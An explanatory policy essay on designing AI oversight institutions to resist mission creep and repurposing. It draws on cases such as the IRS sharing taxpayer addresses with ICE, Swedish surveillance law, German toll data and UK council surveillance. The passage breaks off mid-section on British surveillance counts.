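# Designing AI oversight institutions to resist repurposing and mission creep

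## How oversight capacity comes to serve other ends

AI oversight institutions examine how companies and governments build and use artificial intelligence, and can sometimes intervene. Some are testing centres inside government departments, some are regulators with legal powers, and a few are international inspectorates that have only been proposed. To do their work, they need access to companies' secret information and closed sites, and some also need the power to delay or halt a system. When a government falls or a director leaves, whoever runs the institution next inherits this access and power, and may want to use them for a different purpose.

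Other fields have faced this problem for much longer. Tax agencies, police forces, intelligence services, health authorities and arms inspectors all hold records or powers that someone later wanted to use for another purpose. Legislators have responded with limits on permitted uses, deletion dates, joint approval, independent boards and public reporting. Engineers have added technical checks that reveal little beyond whether a company followed a rule. AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, so any estimate of how well these measures would work for AI is mostly a guess based on experience in those other fields.

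### What an AI overseer holds

Oversight capacity is the information, access, legal powers and technical controls that a body uses to supervise AI. Much of it concerns computing power, because developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists what governments could build on this: reports from developers and cloud companies on the computing power used in each training run, an international register of AI chips, monitoring of the jobs those chips perform, and hardware for enforcing rules on them remotely. Overseers may also get to test the models and receive incident reports, which developers file when a system does harm or nearly does.

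In the United States that last kind of access is voluntary. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It requires agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

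The example inspectorate is an imagined body that keeps a register of large training runs, inspects data centres, and can order a run to stop. Its register lists who is training, where, on how many chips and for how long. Safety staff need this information to decide where to look, but a company could use the same entries to work out what a competitor will release next. Inspectors checking that a run matches its entry may come close to other customers' data. The inspectorate could also use its power to stop dangerous runs against a harmless run by a company that has annoyed the government.

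### Creep, repurposing, capture and hollowing out

Writers on data systems have long complained of "function creep", mostly without saying what they meant by it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, found that nobody had written a paper on the concept itself, and defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". "Proper activity" is the job the system is supposed to do. The change is imperceptible because each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, and transformative because the steps add up to a different kind of system. It is contestable because nobody openly decided on it. For Koops, creep differs from innovation because people worry both about the change itself and that it is "insufficiently acknowledged as transformative".

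An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues instead that function creep is how algorithmic systems normally operate, rather than an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is one of their core features. If Koops is right, forcing the change into the open solves much of the problem. If the essay is right, a stated purpose does little to limit how a system is used, and it is safer to collect less data to begin with.

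Mission creep is the gradual widening of what an institution does, through steps that each look small. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm, says the American order's voluntary framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Scope can also shrink. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected hours before he was due to sign it.

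Repurposing means deliberately turning a capacity built for one end to another. The likeliest AI instance so far is disputed. On June 12, 2026, the US government directed the AI company Anthropic, under export controls, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all users, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The government cited national security, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised the possibility that national security was a pretext. Whether this was repurposing depends on the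 government's motive, which the public evidence doesn't settle.

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that critics fear something like this at the US government's small AI testing centre, where they think officials could soften findings to suit the industry. Nobody has yet shown that a finding was softened. Hollowing out means that an overseer continues to exist but loses its staff, money, independence or publications. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the same centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

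These failures need different remedies. A rule against sharing the register does not help an inspectorate that has no inspectors left. Protecting a director from dismissal helps against a hostile minister, but it also makes a captured director harder to remove.

### Five routes

The most visible route is to amend the law. In Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi traced half a century of changes to Swedish surveillance law, each of which looked modest compared with the one before. A 1973 act allowed phone tapping, with a court order, of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport. It usually covered between zero and three people a year. Official committees considered wider powers in 1988 and 1989 and rejected them. In 2007 a new act gave the Security Service a broader preventive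 mandate, which the government defended by citing the 1973 act as precedent. A 2012 act opened up past communications records, including the locations of phones, and let law enforcement agencies authorise their own requests. Prosecutors took over that decision only in 2019, after a ruling by the EU's highest court.

A register can make the next amendment easier to pass, even if no one planned it that way. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, calls this a cost-lowering slope, in which one measure makes a harsher one easier to carry out and so more likely to pass. On his legal blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he gives the example of gun registration, which came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia, though he grants that it is "impossible to be sure" the registers helped cause it. He also describes "enforcement need" slopes, where evasion of a mild rule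 builds support for stronger powers.

The example inspectorate would face that pressure early. Its register records training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from computing power spent after training, while a model is in use, and that training thresholds work as a first screen but are no longer enough alone. A conscientious inspectorate would therefore ask, with good reason, to monitor use as well, and would end up holding records much closer to what ordinary people do with AI.

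Officials can put a legal power to new uses by reinterpreting the law without changing its text. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the June directive as an "unprecedented" use of export controls (Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). Ten days before the directive, section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 had ruled out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That limit covered only one section of one order, so officials did not breach it by using export controls instead. Similarly, US officials in 2025 relied on an existing exception in tax law to give immigration officers taxpayers' addresses.

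Officials can also share access informally, which requires no legal argument and tends to leave few written records. Someone with access to the register might answer a colleague's questions by phone, or an extra person might join a weekly briefing. Staff at the US testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

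Replacing the people in charge can also redirect an oversight body. Every oversight law leaves choices to the people who apply it, such as which data centre to inspect first, how long a review should take, and when a risk is bad enough to stop a run. A new director can make all of those choices differently from the first day. Turnover may be quick even when nobody forces it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the testing centre's head had resigned.

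Finally, a government can suspend the rules outright in an emergency. After a serious AI-assisted cyberattack, a minister might lift the confidentiality of the register for ninety days, then renew the measure repeatedly. In the Swedish case, the change was slower. Committees had called further exceptions "out of the question" even after the murder of a prime minister in 1986, and that position changed only after the attacks of September 2001 and those in London and Madrid. Parliament then passed a new act rather than suspending the old rules.

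### Why limit an overseer at all

Safeguards matter partly because officials may behave badly, but also because an overseer depends on what companies tell it, and companies tell less to a body they don't trust. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join. Those who join may face questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of tests in which people attack it to find faults. Collecting these details in federal systems also creates a target for hackers. A developer who expects its answers to reach a competitor will give shorter ones, so a credible limit on how the answers are used may get the overseer more information.

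A serious objection is that every limit can also weaken legitimate oversight. In Sweden, for example, the police and the Security Service could direct signals intelligence (the interception of communications) from 2013, on condition that they received nothing about matters in ongoing criminal investigations. The government later pointed out that if intelligence about a planned terrorist attack became strong enough to open an investigation, the reports would have to stop. In 2019 a weaker rule on how the agencies could use the material replaced the condition. Naarttijärvi calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks", in which the purpose of a power stays roughly the same while the limits around it loosen, often in technical language that attracts little public interest.

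The example inspectorate would face the same problem. A strict purpose limit could stop it from warning the police about a weapons plot it discovered during an inspection. Deleting register entries after a year could hide a pattern that takes three years to appear, and a stop order that needs several signatures may arrive after the run has finished. Arguments for loosening such limits also have a built-in advantage, because somebody can describe to a committee a particular case in which a limit did harm, while the harm a limit prevents usually leaves no case to describe.

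### An early list of guardrails

Sastry and colleagues tried to write limits for computing power before most of the machinery existed. Their list of February 2024 is now a piece of history, but it was an early attempt to scope the power and the protection together. They recommended that governments:

- leave small-scale computing and non-AI chips out of the rules;
- build in privacy, for instance with technology that gives a regulator a single bit of information, compliant or not;
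- use controls in advance only where the harm would be too large to compensate afterwards;
- review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least every year;
- surround every control with substantive and procedural safeguards, in statute if possible.

Substantive safeguards restrict what a regulator may demand and from whom. The procedural ones they listed include public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors general, court review and public reports. They added that all these safeguards have to leave some flexibility, because the technology changes quickly.

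Limiting the scope looked easy at the time. By their estimate, AI data-centre chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, and a training run at the American reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million in rented computing. A rule at that level did not affect ordinary people. That boundary is harder to maintain as more computing goes into using models, and the yearly review that can raise an outdated threshold can also lower it. Their preference for statute has held up better, since Trump rescinded the October 2023 executive order behind the threshold on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

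### Four questions for any safeguard

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) in China, sets a sensible test for a kill switch over them: who orders it, under what process, with what appeal and with what public reporting. Those questions concern the power. A safeguard needs its own, about what happens when somebody wants it gone:

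1. Who can undo it?
2. How fast?
3. Would others notice?
4. Can the harm be reversed?

A president acting alone can undo section 3(c) in a day by signing another executive order. Others would probably notice, because executive orders appear in the Federal Register. Changes to the testing framework, which falls under the same order as section 3(c), would be harder to notice. The White House finalised the framework in August 2026 and had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. A change to the threshold could go unseen for a long time.

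Some oversight failures are easier to reverse than others. If an inspectorate wrongly halts a training run, the developer can resume it, though it will lose some time and money. But nobody can recall copied model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, once they have reached a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

### The cases nobody sees

Any judgement about how well safeguards work rests on a biased sample, because undetected misuse is missing from the record and prevented misuse usually leaves no trace. The number of scandals can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose that officials misuse a register 100 times a year and one case in ten comes to light, which gives ten known abuses. The inspectorate then introduces an access log that deters half of the misuse and doubles the chance of discovery. One in five of the remaining 50 abuses now comes to light, so the public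 record still shows ten cases even though misuse has halved.

A clean record is just as ambiguous, since the agency may be careful or may simply be closed to outside scrutiny. Known abuses are better evidence of how a safeguard fails than of how often it fails. Prevention is visible only in unusual records, such as a log of refused requests or a published refusal. Swedish committees published such refusals in 1988 and 1989, but these held for less than twenty years.

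## Purpose limits on data

The example inspectorate's register would be useful to tax inspectors and antitrust lawyers, and to immigration officers who want to know where foreign engineers work. The usual legal defence against such reuse is purpose limitation, a rule that people who obtain data or powers for one stated purpose may not use them for another unless the law lists an exception.

### How a purpose rule works

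A purpose limit applies from the moment data is collected. The inspectorate's founding law might state that companies register training runs so that safety staff can decide which ones to examine. If the tax office later asks for the names of everyone renting large numbers of chips, to find undeclared income, a legal officer sees that this use doesn't fit the stated purpose and checks the exceptions. One might allow disclosure when a judge orders it in a murder case, but none mentions tax, so the officer refuses. If a colleague sends the names anyway, the companies can sue, or a prosecutor can bring charges.

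A purpose limit depends on the people who write, apply and enforce it. Drafters can choose a purpose so broad, such as "public safety", that nearly any use fits it. The legal officer may report to the minister who wants the data. And a company can't sue over a transfer it never hears about.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses an open-ended test to decide whether data collected for one purpose may be used for another. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. Research and statistics generally count as compatible. For other uses, Article 6(4) requires the organisation to weigh any link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could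 affect the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

The organisation makes this judgement itself, and a regulator or court may correct it later. It can skip the test if the people concerned consent, or if an EU or national law authorises the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect something like national security or tax collection. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies. The GDPR covers only data about people. Most entries in a register of training runs are about companies, so the inspectorate would need its own purpose rule.

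Section 6103 of the US tax code instead makes tax information confidential unless an exception on a closed list applies. The executive branch controlled access to tax records until 1976, when Congress changed the law in response to the Watergate scandal and White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes this history. An employee who wilfully discloses confidential tax information commits a felony and can go to prison for up to five years. Taxpayers can sue for at least $1,000 per unlawful disclosure, unless it came from an honest misreading of section 6103.

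An open test handles unforeseen uses better, but an official who wants the data badly enough can usually find a link between two purposes. A closed list requires an act of Congress for any new use. Its weak point is that officials may someday interpret the existing exceptions more broadly than anyone did before.

### Three requests for taxpayers' addresses

That happened in 2025 with section 6103(i)(2), the exception for crimes unrelated to tax. It lets another federal agency obtain limited information without a court order if the agency's head or inspector general asks in writing, gives the taxpayer's name and address, cites the law under investigation and explains why the information is relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the criminal matter may receive the information, and they may use it only for that matter.

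Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, mostly does civil work. But failing to leave the country after a final removal order is also a crime, so ICE can describe many of its cases as criminal investigations. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long said that no law allowed it to disclose tax information for immigration enforcement, and the appeals court later quoted that statement back to the agency, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*.

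In February 2025, ICE first asked the IRS for the addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet details of about 700,000 people with deportation orders. The IRS refused after its reviewers found that the request did not meet the legal conditions. On April 7, the secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security signed an agreement on how ICE could ask for addresses under the exception. Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, resigned in protest, as Bramwell reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* (2026).

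In mid-June ICE asked for data on its "full alien population", more than 7 million people. An ICE official cited criminal investigations into illegal entry, but added that the "primary goal" was to "enrich" the agency's data with recent addresses. The IRS refused again. The head of ICE had not made the request in writing, and nobody had attested that ICE would use the data only for criminal cases.

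The third request came on June 27 and covered about 1.28 million people. ICE named one employee as personally and directly engaged in all of the more than one million investigations. The official who had directed the second legal review told IRS staff to send nothing until he approved. Treasury officials then told the IRS to get approval from someone else, who gave it the same day. On August 7 the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses.

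Congress did not amend section 6103 between the refusals and the transfer. The purpose rule worked only while the people applying it were free to say no, and their superiors ended that by picking a different reviewer. An AI inspectorate that copied section 6103 exactly would still have this weakness unless its law also protected the people who approve disclosures.

### Why so few requests succeeded

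The IRS filled under 4% of the third request, but an inquiry by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, makes it hard to believe that the safeguards caught most of the rest. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) describes an automated script that compared ICE's file with tax records. The script often needed exact matches, and ICE's file was messy. When ICE supplied no taxpayer number, having "AVENUE" in one record and "AVE" in the other was enough to prevent a match. A missing space between two first names could prevent one even when ICE did supply the number.

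The script was also too lax in checking that ICE had supplied an address. It looked only for a five-digit or nine-digit number that might be a postal code, so it accepted entries like "refused to provide U.S. address" if a string of digits followed. It also accepted nonexistent codes such as 99999.

TIGTA did not count how many failures each problem caused, and the IRS said it had also rejected records for failing to meet its conditions. Still, formatting errors clearly blocked some addresses that the script was meant to release. Such errors are poor protection, since ICE could fix its file and ask again. Anyone judging a purpose rule by the share of requests refused also needs to know why they were refused.

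### What the courts decided

Three lawsuits led to appeals, and the first two rulings can be reconciled because the plaintiffs challenged different things. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, immigrant organisations challenged the April agreement as written. A trial judge declined to block it in May 2025, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed on February 24, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026), Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the exception covers addresses and does not mention a court order. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress never meant the exception to be used for collecting addresses in bulk, but the court found no such limit in the text.

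The Center for Taxpayer Rights, a nonprofit that helps low-income people with their taxes, challenged the IRS's actual sharing of taxpayer data with ICE. On November 21, 2025, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly barred the IRS from sharing more data with ICE unless it strictly complied with the exception. She found that the IRS had probably broken the law, partly because ICE had named only one recipient. She also faulted it for dropping its old policy of strict confidentiality without explaining why or considering the taxpayers who had relied on it.

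In February 2026 a senior IRS official, Dottie Romo, admitted in a sworn declaration that the agency had sent addresses in response to incomplete requests. Judge Kollar-Kotelly then wrote on February 26 that the IRS had violated the tax code "approximately 42,695 times". The IRS's own estimate was less than 5% of the 47,289 records, or fewer than about 2,400. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the IRS had matched 42,695 people by name and taxpayer number without cross-checking ICE's address for them. Kollar-Kotelly remarked that under this system ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address. The two figures differ because she counted every disclosure made without that check, while the IRS counted those where ICE's address was visibly defective.

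The government called the faulty disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of a lawful policy, Shaw reported in *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. But its lawyer agreed in court that the way the IRS shared the data did not comply with section 6103, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*.

On September 8, 2026, a D.C. Circuit panel unanimously upheld the block. It found that the IRS procedure probably broke the law by not requiring ICE to supply an address and by not limiting disclosure to people personally and directly engaged in a case. The government complained that the order hindered criminal investigations, which the court called "a gripe with Congress, not the court". Judge Patricia Millett sat on both appeal panels, and the two rulings are compatible. ICE may ask for addresses for criminal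 cases, and the IRS may provide them, but only if each request meets every condition.

The detailed conditions mattered more here than the general statement of purpose. Judges could easily check whether a form had an address on it, but it would have been difficult to prove that ICE secretly meant to use the addresses for civil deportations. An open test like the GDPR's would probably have been harder for them to apply, because the government could have argued about links and context.

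### The addresses already sent

An order to stop sharing data does not undo earlier disclosures. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* quotes the judges as saying that unlawful disclosures would probably be "difficult or impossible to remedy".

On January 23, 2026, the Treasury told the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, about the faulty disclosures. It asked for help in preventing the records from spreading and ensuring their "appropriate disposal", according to FedScoop's *IRS official says agency improperly shared some taxpayer data with ICE*. On February 5, a federal judge in Massachusetts, in the third lawsuit, barred Homeland Security and ICE from viewing, copying or using the IRS data. Romo said in a declaration filed six days later that both agencies had confirmed they would leave the data alone while the lawsuits continued,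 which falls well short of deleting them.

The government appealed, arguing that the Massachusetts order was hindering criminal law enforcement (TaxProf Blog, *Government Seeks to Resume Taxpayer Info Sharing With ICE*, 2026). At the October 7 hearing, judges of the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it access nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. News coverage had shown no ruling by early December. For now, the IRS may send more addresses only in strict compliance with the law, and ICE may not use the ones it has.

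Outsiders cannot easily verify that ICE is keeping to this. Agencies that receive tax data must show that they can protect it, and a 2023 IRS review of ICE had found security problems that were still unresolved when ICE received the addresses. ICE had missed three consecutive deadlines for filing a plan to fix them. In July 2025 it filed a plan that gave no completion date, and by May 2026 it had not provided the next update. The IRS did not carry out an inspection due in April 2026 because the staff responsible had been furloughed in a partial government shutdown.

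In June 2026, ICE also agreed a contract with a private provider for taxpayer identification numbers of the kind the IRS can issue to undocumented immigrants. TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026) records criticism of such deals as a way around the court orders. A purpose rule binds the agency that collected the data but does little about similar data sold by others. Data brokers could presumably also sell estimates of who is renting AI chips.

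People have reason to avoid an agency they no longer trust. Shaw cites an estimate from the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, that the data sharing could reduce tax revenue by more than $300 billion between 2026 and 2035. The estimate depends on how many immigrants stop filing tax returns. The Center for Taxpayer Rights told the court that interest in its free help had already fallen significantly.

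### When the legislature changes the purpose

In the tax case, officials stretched an old exception. A legislature can instead suspend the purpose rule or write a new exception, leaving no violation for a court to find.

The US Census Bureau collected names and addresses in 1940 under a promise of confidentiality. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the military counts of people of Japanese ancestry for small areas, in some cities down to the block, which helped the army round them up. These tables contained no names, so they did not break the confidentiality rule as people then understood it. In March 1942, the Second War Powers Act let the bureau give other agencies information about individuals for war purposes. Margo Anderson, a historian, and William Seltzer, a statistician, showed in 2007 that the bureau had shared such information. In August 1943, the Treasury secretary asked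 for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied a list of 79 people within about a week.

Researchers took more than sixty years to document that transfer. The tables also illustrate a separate risk for AI oversight, because a count can identify its subject when few others fit the same description. Only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, so an inspectorate that published "one run above the threshold in this county" would in effect name the developer.

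Eurodac changed more gradually. The EU opened this fingerprint database in 2003 to work out which member state should handle an asylum claim. A 2013 regulation let police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, search it from July 2015 in cases of terrorism and other serious crime. They had to search other fingerprint databases first and show that searching Eurodac was necessary in a specific case. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had objected that the European Commission had not shown why policing required asylum seekers' data. A 2024 regulation added facial images, lowered the minimum age from 14 to 6, and made controlling irregular migration one of the system's aims. Each extension went through the full public legislative process, so Eurodac's original purpose limit mainly ensured that the changes were debated.

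Germany's motorway toll system shows that a purpose limit can survive demands of this kind. The system records where lorries travel, which would help detectives. The original toll law restricted the data to toll purposes, but in 2003 a local court in Gummersbach let investigators have some of the data under the general rules of criminal procedure. Parliament responded by adding a sentence that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize toll data under any other law. In 2006 a regional court in Magdeburg relied on the stricter wording to refuse a request from prosecutors.

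The ban could make serious crimes harder to investigate. Between 2008 and 2013 a lorry driver fired at hundreds of vehicles on German motorways. Police could not use toll data to find him, and eventually caught him by installing their own number-plate readers along the routes. The head of the Federal Criminal Police Office argued afterwards that investigators should have access to toll data for serious crimes, and the interior minister raised the idea in coalition talks that autumn, but the ban remained. Interior ministers had made similar demands after an earlier killing, also without success.

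The added sentence probably explains a good deal of this. An ordinary purpose clause leaves open whether a prosecutor's general power to seize evidence overrides it. The German text rules that out, so anyone who wants the data has to persuade parliament to repeal a specific promise. Political support also mattered, and we can't tell from a single success which mattered more. Still, the sentence is easy to write, and a law creating an AI register could include one like it.

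### The wall before September 2001

The best-known argument against purpose limits comes from the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before the attacks, restrictions known as "the wall" separated American intelligence work from criminal investigation. Critics blamed the wall for keeping apart people who might have found some of the hijackers.

The wall had a reasonable origin. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 let the government spy on suspected foreign agents under looser conditions than those for an ordinary criminal wiretap. Courts took this to mean that gathering intelligence had to be the primary purpose of the surveillance, since prosecutors could otherwise have used the act to avoid the stricter criminal rules. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures for how FBI agents working on intelligence cases could share information with prosecutors.

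The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that officials misunderstood and misapplied these procedures almost from the start. The procedures governed contact between FBI agents and prosecutors, and did not stop the FBI's intelligence agents from talking to its criminal investigators. Yet agents came to believe that they could not share anything from this kind of surveillance with criminal investigators, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them at all.

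In late August 2001 the FBI was looking for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who soon afterwards helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. A criminal investigator working on the bombing of the USS Cole asked to join the search. An FBI analyst told him that the rules forbade it, but the 9/11 Commission later found that they did not. He could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case, and the National Security Agency had already approved passing its information to him. The confusion kept some of the people who knew most about al-Qaeda out of the search.

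The rule itself contributed to the staff's mistakes. People apply a rule as they understand it, and agents could expect trouble for sharing too much but usually faced none for sharing too little. Any purpose rule with penalties will push staff toward withholding information. In October 2001 Congress loosened the requirement, so that gathering intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of the surveillance. The following year, a special appeals court held that the 1978 act had never required the wall.

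This is a reason for an AI inspectorate to write down the urgent exceptions in advance, with examples. An inspector who finds signs of a weapons plot in a data centre should already know that the law allows a call to the police, and what information to leave out of that call. A lawyer who can answer within the hour would also help. The inspectorate can do all this without giving the police access to the whole register.

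### What AI laws let officials pass on

AI laws so far cover the secrecy of data more fully than the purposes for which it may be used. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, particularly trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

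The exceptions are broad. The article still lets authorities exchange information with one another and issue warnings, and it does not affect duties to provide information under national criminal law. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed adequate confidentiality agreements.

EU competition law limits the reuse of information more strictly. Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs the Commission's antitrust investigations, allows officials to use information only for the purpose for which they collected it. Article 78 of the AI Act has no equally direct limit. An authority that kept a developer's documents confidential but used them to help draft an unrelated industrial policy might not clearly violate the article. Article 78 also sets no penalty for officials who leak. Any penalty depends on national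 law and, for Commission staff, on the EU's general rules of professional secrecy. The act's large fines are mainly for companies.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a competitor or journalist can't use a records request to get them.

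Other officials can get incident reports far more easily. The office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the act neither requires them to refuse nor limits what the recipient may do with a report. Federal recipients could include immigration officers, export-control officials and the Pentagon, as well as safety researchers at the testing centre. A developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the act has no matching penalty for an official who passes on a report for the wrong reason.

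New York's RAISE Act, which amendments in 2026 made similar to California's law, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The Californian provisions lack nearly all the requirements that the judges in the tax case could enforce under section 6103. No agency has to explain in writing why it needs a particular report, name the people who will read it, or promise to use it for only one matter. If a federal agency received an incident report and used it against the company in an unrelated dispute, the company would struggle to identify a provision of SB 53 that the agency had violated.

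## Purpose limits on legal powers

The example inspectorate could halt a harmless run to punish the company behind it. A rule about data would not prevent this, because an official with the authority to sign the order needs no secret information to do so. Legislators can tie such authority to a purpose, usually by combining several methods.

Legislators can start with a narrow mandate. The law might let the inspectorate stop a training run that is likely to produce a model able to help with a biological weapon, and give it no power over other runs. A threshold of seriousness excludes minor matters, for instance by requiring a suspected offence that carries at least six months in prison. The law can also require someone outside the inspectorate, usually a judge, to approve an order before it takes effect. The company can challenge the order in court afterwards by arguing that the official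 used the power for a purpose the law doesn't allow, which lawyers call improper-purpose review.

As in the tax case, judges can check written conditions more easily than motives. Two officials could sign identical orders, one out of concern about a weapon and the other for revenge.

### Proving a bad motive

Officials occasionally state their purpose openly, so nobody has to prove it. In 1975, when the price of a British colour television licence was about to rise, thousands of people bought new ones early at the old price. The Home Office threatened to revoke these licences unless the holders paid the difference. In *Congreve v Home Office*, the Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful because Parliament had not created the power to revoke licences as a way of raising money.

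EU courts will annul a measure for "misuse of powers" only if objective, relevant and consistent evidence shows that officials adopted it solely or mainly for an improper purpose, which applicants seldom manage to prove.

American law gives a company that has criticised the government a somewhat better chance. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a case brought by Anthropic, sets out the test. The company must show that the constitution protects its speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way regardless, not just that it could have.

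A company can also argue that the official reason is a pretext. But judges reviewing an agency's decision normally look only at the documents the agency itself compiled, which won't reveal an improper motive if officials never put it in writing. Judges may admit other evidence once a challenger has shown signs of bad faith, so the company needs some proof of motive before it can use that evidence. Officials also tend to have several motives at once, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them on national security.

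### Watching a family in Poole

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) let many public bodies, including local councils, carry out "directed surveillance", secretly watching particular people without entering their homes or cars. By 2008 councils could do this only to prevent or detect crime or prevent disorder. A senior officer of the same council approved the surveillance.

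Between February 10 and March 3, 2008, Poole Borough Council in Dorset secretly watched Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children. Paton had applied for a place at a popular primary school, and officials suspected that the family didn't live in its catchment area. They tracked the family and their car and examined their rubbish, according to *LANDMARK IPT DECISION ON LOCAL AUTHORITY’S USE OF RIPA* on the legal blog Panopticon. The council told Paton about the operation only after it was over, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authority loses school catchment surveillance case*. There might never have been a legal case if the council hadn't told her.

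The family complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the special court that hears surveillance cases, and won on July 29, 2010, more than two years after the surveillance ended. The council had wanted to find out where the family lived and, if necessary, keep the child out of the school. In *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010), the tribunal found that this was not a proper purpose under RIPA and that the surveillance also breached the family's right to privacy. It noted that neither the application for surveillance nor the approval named a specific crime. The paperwork helped the family because the judges could compare the council's stated reasons with those the act allowed.

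Poole apologised and stopped using RIPA for school places. Other councils had not promised to do the same, and the UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that the ruling might not prevent similar surveillance. A more careful council could presumably have named a crime as its purpose on the form.

Parliament then tightened the rules. From November 1, 2012, councils in England and Wales needed a magistrate's approval in addition to their own officer's. They could use directed surveillance only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for sales of alcohol or tobacco to children. The threshold would probably have ruled out the Poole operation. Fraud meets it, with a maximum sentence of ten years, but the Fraud Act covers gains and losses of money or property, and a school place is hard to describe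 as either.

### Why the British counts fell

The Office of Surveillance Commissioners, which inspected this kind of surveillance, published yearly totals for public bodies outside law enforcement. These bodies authorised directed surveillance about 9,900 times in 2008–09, 8,500 times in 2009–10, 5,800 times in 2012–13, 4,400 times in 2013–14 and 2,200 times in 2014–15.

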